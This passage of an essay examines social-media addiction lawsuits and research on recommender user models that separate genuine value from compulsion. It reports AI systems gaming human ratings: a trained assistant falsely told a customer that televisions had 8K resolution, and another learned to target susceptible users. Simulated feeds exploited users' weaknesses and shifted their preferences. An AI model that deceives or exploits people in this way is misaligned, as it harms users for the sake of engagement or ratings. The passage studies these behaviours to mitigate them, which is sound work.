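The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., said the companies had designed their apps to encourage compulsive use, which caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* reports that her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling, notifications and algorithmic amplification, not content. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but was not a viable defence against this argument. She won $3 million in compensation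 and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta has to pay two-thirds of the total.

The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. In October a Meta spokesperson said that the company stood by its record and had been building safety tools for more than a decade, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, asked the judge to overturn the verdict. The judge refused in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and the companies have said they will appeal.

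The companies deny intending to addict anyone, but a company can be negligent without that intention. A company that maximises engagement may misread people in good faith, like the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, and a court may still ask whether it should have noticed the mistake.

The verdict in K.G.M.'s case is also weak evidence about other users. The jury had to decide whether these products had harmed one person, and she may have been unusually vulnerable. To estimate the effect on all users, researchers would need randomised experiments like those of Allcott and colleagues.

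Later cases have added little evidence because they were settled or dropped. The plaintiffs in the next two cases selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company. In the most recent case, brought by two teenagers, Snap settled on 2 November, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. A settlement does not show that a claim was true, since companies may settle to avoid the cost of a trial as well as the risk of losing.

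Meta's largest settlement could produce better evidence than the trials. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory, with about $5 billion of that conditional on similar deals with its competitors. It also promised changes for children on Instagram and Facebook, including a hard cap on daily use, pauses, limits on "like" counts, and no push notifications during school hours on weekdays (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

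Removing notifications takes away a cue, so measuring how often children open the app during lessons could help researchers distinguish habit from craving. Florida rejected the settlement, so if Meta does not make the same changes there, researchers might be able to compare children in Florida with children elsewhere. They would need Meta's data for this.

### What companies know from their own records

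Internal documents can show what a company measured, what its staff concluded and what managers did next. They may matter to juries as well as researchers. In California, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, and consciously disregarding people's safety can meet that standard.

The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling before a trial keeps insider documents out of the public domain and spares executives from testifying. Meta settled with the states a day after the head of Instagram testified and before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did. The documents that do emerge in court are not a fair sample, because each side selects the ones that help its case.

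Even a damaging internal document may not show what caused the harm. A company's chart might show, for example, that teenagers who open an app more than 50 times a day sleep an hour less than others. That would prove the company had measured both and knew they were correlated, but not that the app kept the teenagers awake, since those who sleep badly may reach for their phones more often.

Documents about a company's experiments would be more informative. Platforms routinely give a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. This is a sound way to measure the feature's effects, but only on the outcomes the platform records. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update compared ratings and usage, so it could show that people liked the model, but not that its replies were encouraging some of them to make rash decisions.

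TikTok may hold more direct evidence about rabbit holes. According to Martin, an internal review first reported by Bloomberg found that the company had withheld design changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from TikTok about his death.

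The review suggests that TikTok knew of the risk and had developed a response to it. One death in the control group is not enough to tell whether the changes would have prevented it. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with its other users could show the average effect of the changes. TikTok could check its viewing logs to see whether people who had the changes saw fewer such videos, but it would have had to ask them whether they also felt better.

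## What a better user model would have to represent

To tell a satisfied viewer from a hooked one, a user model would need at least six kinds of information that ranking models usually lack. Companies already hold some of this information, but they would have to run experiments or ask people to get the rest.

A better user model would need a memory of past exposure, including what the person has seen, how much and when. A viewing log contains the raw data, but the model also has to estimate how quickly the effects fade. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes a hidden quantity called interest, which falls as a person keeps watching. Habit works more slowly and in the opposite direction, since heavy use this month tends to raise use next month. Someone can be tired of an app tonight and still be more attached to it than they were in spring, so the model needs at least two memories that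 fade at different speeds.

The model must also represent the cues that trigger each visit. A platform knows when it sent a notification and whether the person opened the app from it. It could vary the timing at random to find out which visits depend on notifications. Other cues are harder to record. Location data might show that someone is at a bus stop, but many people would refuse to share it for privacy reasons, and a platform could learn about a bad day at work only if the person reported it.

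Wanting, liking and endorsed preference each need a separate measurement. Taps can measure wanting, and a rating just after a video ends can measure liking. For endorsed preference, the company could ask users what they would prefer the day before, or what they would have preferred the next morning. Lerman points out that quick reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so a model trained only to predict behaviour will favour quick reactions.

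To estimate what people would have wanted without the system, a company needs a comparison group, such as randomly chosen users who get a chronological feed. That group should include new users, because people who have already used the algorithm may keep following the accounts it led them to, as users did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

Detecting differences in susceptibility requires large samples. Detecting the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found takes about 400 people per version of an assistant. If only a susceptible 2% of users showed a similar effect, a company that could not identify them in advance would need about 20,000 people per version to include 400 of them.

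Some effects appear only after weeks, so the company has to keep people in the same experimental group for months and repeat its questions. It also has to link each person's visits over time, which Anthropic's study of Claude did not do.

### From behaviour to states of mind

The general difficulty, described in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), is that a system's goal often depends on a mental state, such as a preference, while its data record only behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return, then uses the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. A company with a log of clicks likewise needs a theory of how mental states produce clicks. More data will improve its predictions of clicks but cannot replace the theory.

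A better user model could start by representing that some actions are more automatic than others. The paper describes an audit of Facebook in which the main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or a different religion in India, even after the auditors allowed for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued these posts about as much as posts from friends of their own race or religion. The friend-suggestion algorithm did not show the same pattern, possibly because people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports this explanation.

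A company could compare quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading to the end or commenting. Where the two favour different content, the log is a poor guide to what people want. But even the slowest recorded actions may be partly automatic, as when someone spends a while writing an angry comment. Estimating what people would choose with full deliberation means extending the trend from quick to slow actions beyond the data, which requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour. Psychologists have built few that are precise enough.

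Surveys can supply some of the missing information. A company can ask a small sample of people what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar people. In 2023, Kleinberg et al. knew of no formal technique that fully combined psychology and machine learning in this way. They argue that partial corrections are still useful. Search engines, for example, improved when they corrected for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page.

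### What one button can reveal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used data that Twitter already collected on when people clicked "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. They assumed that nobody who clicks this values the notification, and used that assumption to work out what every other action implies about value.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how. Suppose people value half of their notifications and watch 30% of the attached videos. They watch only 10% of the videos attached to notifications they mark "See less often". If those notifications are typical of the ones people don't value, people must watch 50% of the videos attached to the ones they do value, because the average of 10% and 50% is 30%. The probability that someone who watches the video values the notification is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 83%.

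In reality those notifications are not typical, because people often open one before deciding that they want fewer like it. When the model ignored this, it treated most actions as signs that the person did not value the notification. Watching the video lowered the estimated probability of value from 50% to 25%. Once the researchers included the link between opening a notification and clicking "See less often", the estimates looked more sensible:

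| What the person did | Estimated probability that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

These estimates come from three days of Twitter's own data, so the method works at the scale of a platform with millions of users. Milli and colleagues mainly checked that the results matched their expectations, for instance that a like is stronger evidence of value than a click. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers but do not report doing so.

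The last row of the table shows the method's weakness. People who cannot look away from something may seldom ask to see less of it, so the model treats a long stare as near-certain evidence of value. This problem comes from the choice of button, not the mathematics. A button labelled "I spent longer on this than I meant to" could anchor an estimate of regret in the same way, if people used it honestly.

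### What return visits can reveal

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, tried to separate value from impulse by studying the time between visits. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a useful session keeps bringing a person back for a long time, while a merely moreish one creates an urge to return that soon fades. ("System 2" is a common name in psychology for slow, deliberate thinking.) They model the rate of a person's visits at time $t$ as

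$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\Big[a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and the sum covers all earlier visits, at times $t'$. Each visit leads directly to an average of $a$ further visits through moreishness and $b$ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the person saw. The effects fade at speeds $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and the researchers assume that moreishness fades faster.

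The two speeds are 4 and 1 in most of the simulations. If the unit of time is a day, we can compare a moreish session ($a$ = 0.4, $b$ = 0.1) with a useful one ($a$ = 0.1, $b$ = 0.4).

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after the moreish session | Extra visits per day after the useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

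Both sessions lead directly to half an extra visit on average, so a count of visits could not distinguish them, but the timing of the visits can. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing reveals how much each kind of content contributes to each effect. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different speeds, that the sessions contain enough variety, and that what the feed shows does not depend on when the person visited before. Most real feeds would break the last condition, because they choose posts using the person's history.

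The researchers tested the method on data they generated from the same model. Ranking items by estimated usefulness achieved the highest usefulness possible. Ranking them by usefulness and moreishness combined, a stand-in for engagement, achieved little more than half as much, even when the two were only slightly opposed. The method could not separate usefulness from moreishness when their effects faded equally fast.

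It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. A real person visiting ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that much data. A company would probably have to pool the records of similar people, as the paper suggests, but pooling could hide the rare users who differ most from everyone else.

The larger problem is that habit also produces return visits, and its effects fade slowly. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, past use still affected use several weeks later. The method would tend to count these visits as evidence that an app has lasting value, even for someone who opens it purely out of habit.

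This does more harm when some kinds of content build habits faster than others. If every visit strengthens the habit equally, the person returns more often, but the model doesn't attribute the returns to any particular kind of post, so the ranking may still be sound. If short videos build the habit fastest, the model will rate them as the most useful, and the feed will show more of them. The method can also underrate extremely useful content, such as a video that shows someone how to fix a leaking tap, because it may give them no reason to come back.

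Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their goals. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated, and expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to usefulness than engagement. That is plausible for typical users, but much less so for people who have tried to leave and failed. A company could check by asking a sample of returning users whether they had meant to come back.

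### Combining ratings with choices

A newer method combines what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item two scores for each person. "Enrichment" is the value the person gets from it, and "temptation" is its pull regardless of value. They assume that both scores affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings because people reflect more when they rate. Comparing choices with ratings then gives an estimate of how tempting each item is and how susceptible each person is to temptation.

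The method also considers what people would do if they did not take the recommendation. For example, one author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, but finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Suppose a person's choices depend 25% on enrichment and 75% on temptation, and their alternative this evening is a gambling site.

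| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Gambling site | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

The person gambles if the system recommends the documentary but watches the science show if it recommends that instead, so the second-best programme does them more good. The same method may recommend something dull, or nothing at all, to a student who ought to be revising.

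In simulations, this method gave people more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings did. It also did better in a test with real film ratings from the MovieLens website, though Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks. The simulated people in both tests chose as the model assumes, so the results show that the method works if those assumptions are true. The method also needs an estimate of how worthwhile people's alternatives are. The researchers suggest getting this from brief surveys, but a company has an obvious interest in underestimating it.

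### Predicting how a feed will change people

None of these three methods represents a change in what a person wants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to predict such changes before a company releases a new feed, in four steps:

1. Train a model on past records to infer people's preferences and predict their next choices.
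2. Use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under the new feed.
3. Simulate the same people with a feed of random posts, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.
4. Train the new feed to suit each person's preferences as they become, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with random posts.

They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The table shows how well the recommendations suited each version of the users.

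| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Feed trained only for engagement | Feed trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As the feed has changed them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| As they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| As they would have been with random posts | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The feed trained only for engagement changed users so much that its recommendations had no value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, which few companies would accept willingly. The penalised feed did better in the last two rows partly because the researchers trained it on those scores. In a better test, the method had to learn how preferences change, as it would with real people, and it still worked, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

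Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement, and they gave the method a model of how preferences lead to choices. With real users, changing preferences may not increase engagement, and behaviour alone cannot establish how preferences lead to choices. The penalty also combines two of the eight objectives in the later comparison by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, initial reward and natural shifts, and shares their faults. If someone is already addicted when the records begin, protecting their initial preferences preserves the addiction.

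### Ratings after the outcome

For assistants, the simplest change is to ask for ratings later. People usually rate advice before acting on it, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations without improving the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

In one test, a small language model advised customers who could not see the products' specifications. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if it didn't meet the customer's requirement and between 0 and 1 if it did, with 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. When they trained the model on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. For example, the model learned to tell a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three available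 had 8K resolution, when none did. After training on ratings given with hindsight, it answered truthfully, and both satisfaction and the purchase score rose.

The model that simulates the outcome does not need the conversation as input. If the conversation is left out, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably, even if the simulation is inaccurate. During training, another language model simulated the customers and gave the ratings. But Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, in which hindsight training improved both satisfaction and actual results.

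Hindsight helps much less when the outcome doesn't expose the mistake. A buyer soon finds out whether a television is 8K, but in the study of Claude, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly. To discourage an assistant from fostering dependence, the rater would have to see a believable simulation of the person months later, and current simulated users do not form habits or relapse as people do.

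### A model of people's weaknesses

A model that met all six requirements would record which cues a person cannot resist and when they are most likely to give in. That information would be as useful to a company for exploiting the person as for protecting them.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make this objection with a formal example. Each day a system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Five features of a video concern the user's real preferences, such as genre. Five others concern tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches the whole video is

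$$P = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The value to the user is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$, and doing something else is worth 0. Take two videos:

| Video | $\Delta_R^2$ | $\Delta_p^2$ | Chance of a full view | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
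| Suits the user, few tricks | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% | +5 |
| Suits the user less, well-chosen tricks | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% | −5 |

A system that maximises full views picks the second video. In simulations with 150 users, a system that modelled both their preferences and their weaknesses got about 77% of its videos watched in full, and left users worse off by about 2.4 on average. A system that chose the video best suited to the user's preferences got about 46% watched in full and left users about 3 better off. Among the systems that maximised full views, the one that at first modelled only preferences did the least harm, and the one that at first modelled only weaknesses started by exploiting them as much as it could.

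Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, instead of learning their biases and then deducing their values from behaviour. That would rule out several of the methods in this section. But in their own simulation, the systems that maximised views all moved towards the same harmful result over time, because each learned the user's weaknesses from what the user watched. Withholding the information delayed the harm without preventing it. The objective made the lasting difference. (The size of the harm depends on the formula for value, which they chose.)

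The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained likewise learned to target a susceptible 2% of users without any explicit model of susceptibility. A company that refuses to model people's weaknesses may still build a system that exploits them, and it will have no way to notice. The objection is therefore strongest as a warning about who uses such a model and for what. *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, for example, models people's fatigue to increase their long-term engagement. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could gain daily users by making every session moreish enough to bring people back.

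### Ways to limit the danger

A company could use the model only for audits, checking a new feed or assistant before release without training on the results. The preference-shift experiments give this some support. The learned model of users correctly ranked the penalised feed above the feed trained only for engagement. But it scored the engagement feed at 7.17 on the combined measure when the true score was 3.36, making a harmful feed look much less harmful than it was. Such an audit is better for comparing two feeds than for certifying one as safe. If developers keep revising a feed until it passes, they are also optimising for the audit, only more slowly than if they trained on its results. An outside auditor who kept the model private would make this harder.

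Developers could instead remove the system's incentive to influence people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this by scoring each action as if it had no effect on a chosen part of the world, such as the user's preferences. Suppose a true-crime video has a 20% chance of a click now, but changes the viewer's tastes so that the chance of a click on each of the next ten videos rises from 30% to 60%. A cooking video has a 40% chance now and leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged. Ordinary training favours the true-crime video, which yields 6.2 expected clicks (0.2 + 6) against 3.4 (0.4 + 3) for the cooking video. The path-specific objective counts the later videos at 30% in both cases, so it favours the cooking video by 3.4 to 3.2.

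The system can still change people by accident. If the true-crime video had a 50% chance of a click now, the system would show it, and the viewer would acquire the taste anyway. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be bad. Habit formation fits that condition poorly, because repetition can create a habit whether or not the system gains from it. Farquhar and colleagues also note that experiments cannot identify the effects needed for the objective beyond a single step. A developer would have to rely on a model of how the person's preferences would have developed, which is the kind of user model the objection is about.

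Direct controls need much less inference, because people say what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets people steer a recommender in ordinary language, and Meta has released a feature of this kind. Controls can work well when a company honours them, as voluntary time limits did in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, but a platform can give them too little weight. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that recommenders consider users' settings and explicit feedback, but most still optimise some form of engagement at their core. Controls also don't help someone whose feed has already changed what they ask for.

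The remaining option is to limit design features without modelling anyone, for example by turning off autoplay, stopping notifications at night or capping daily use. The company then has no such model to misuse, and the limits protect rare heavy users without anyone having to identify them. But the limits treat everyone alike. A daily cap takes as much viewing from Ann, who means to watch every evening, as from Ben, who is trying to stop. Making the limit a default that people can change in advance, but not in the middle of a session, would restrict Ann less and still help Ben.

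Such limits are harder to write for assistants, because the harm often lies in what the assistant says. A ban on flattery, for example, would have to define flattery. But developers can adjust some properties of an assistant for everyone, such as the relationship-seeking style that Kirk and colleagues varied. A developer could keep that style below the level at which attachment peaked in their trial, without predicting which users would become attached.
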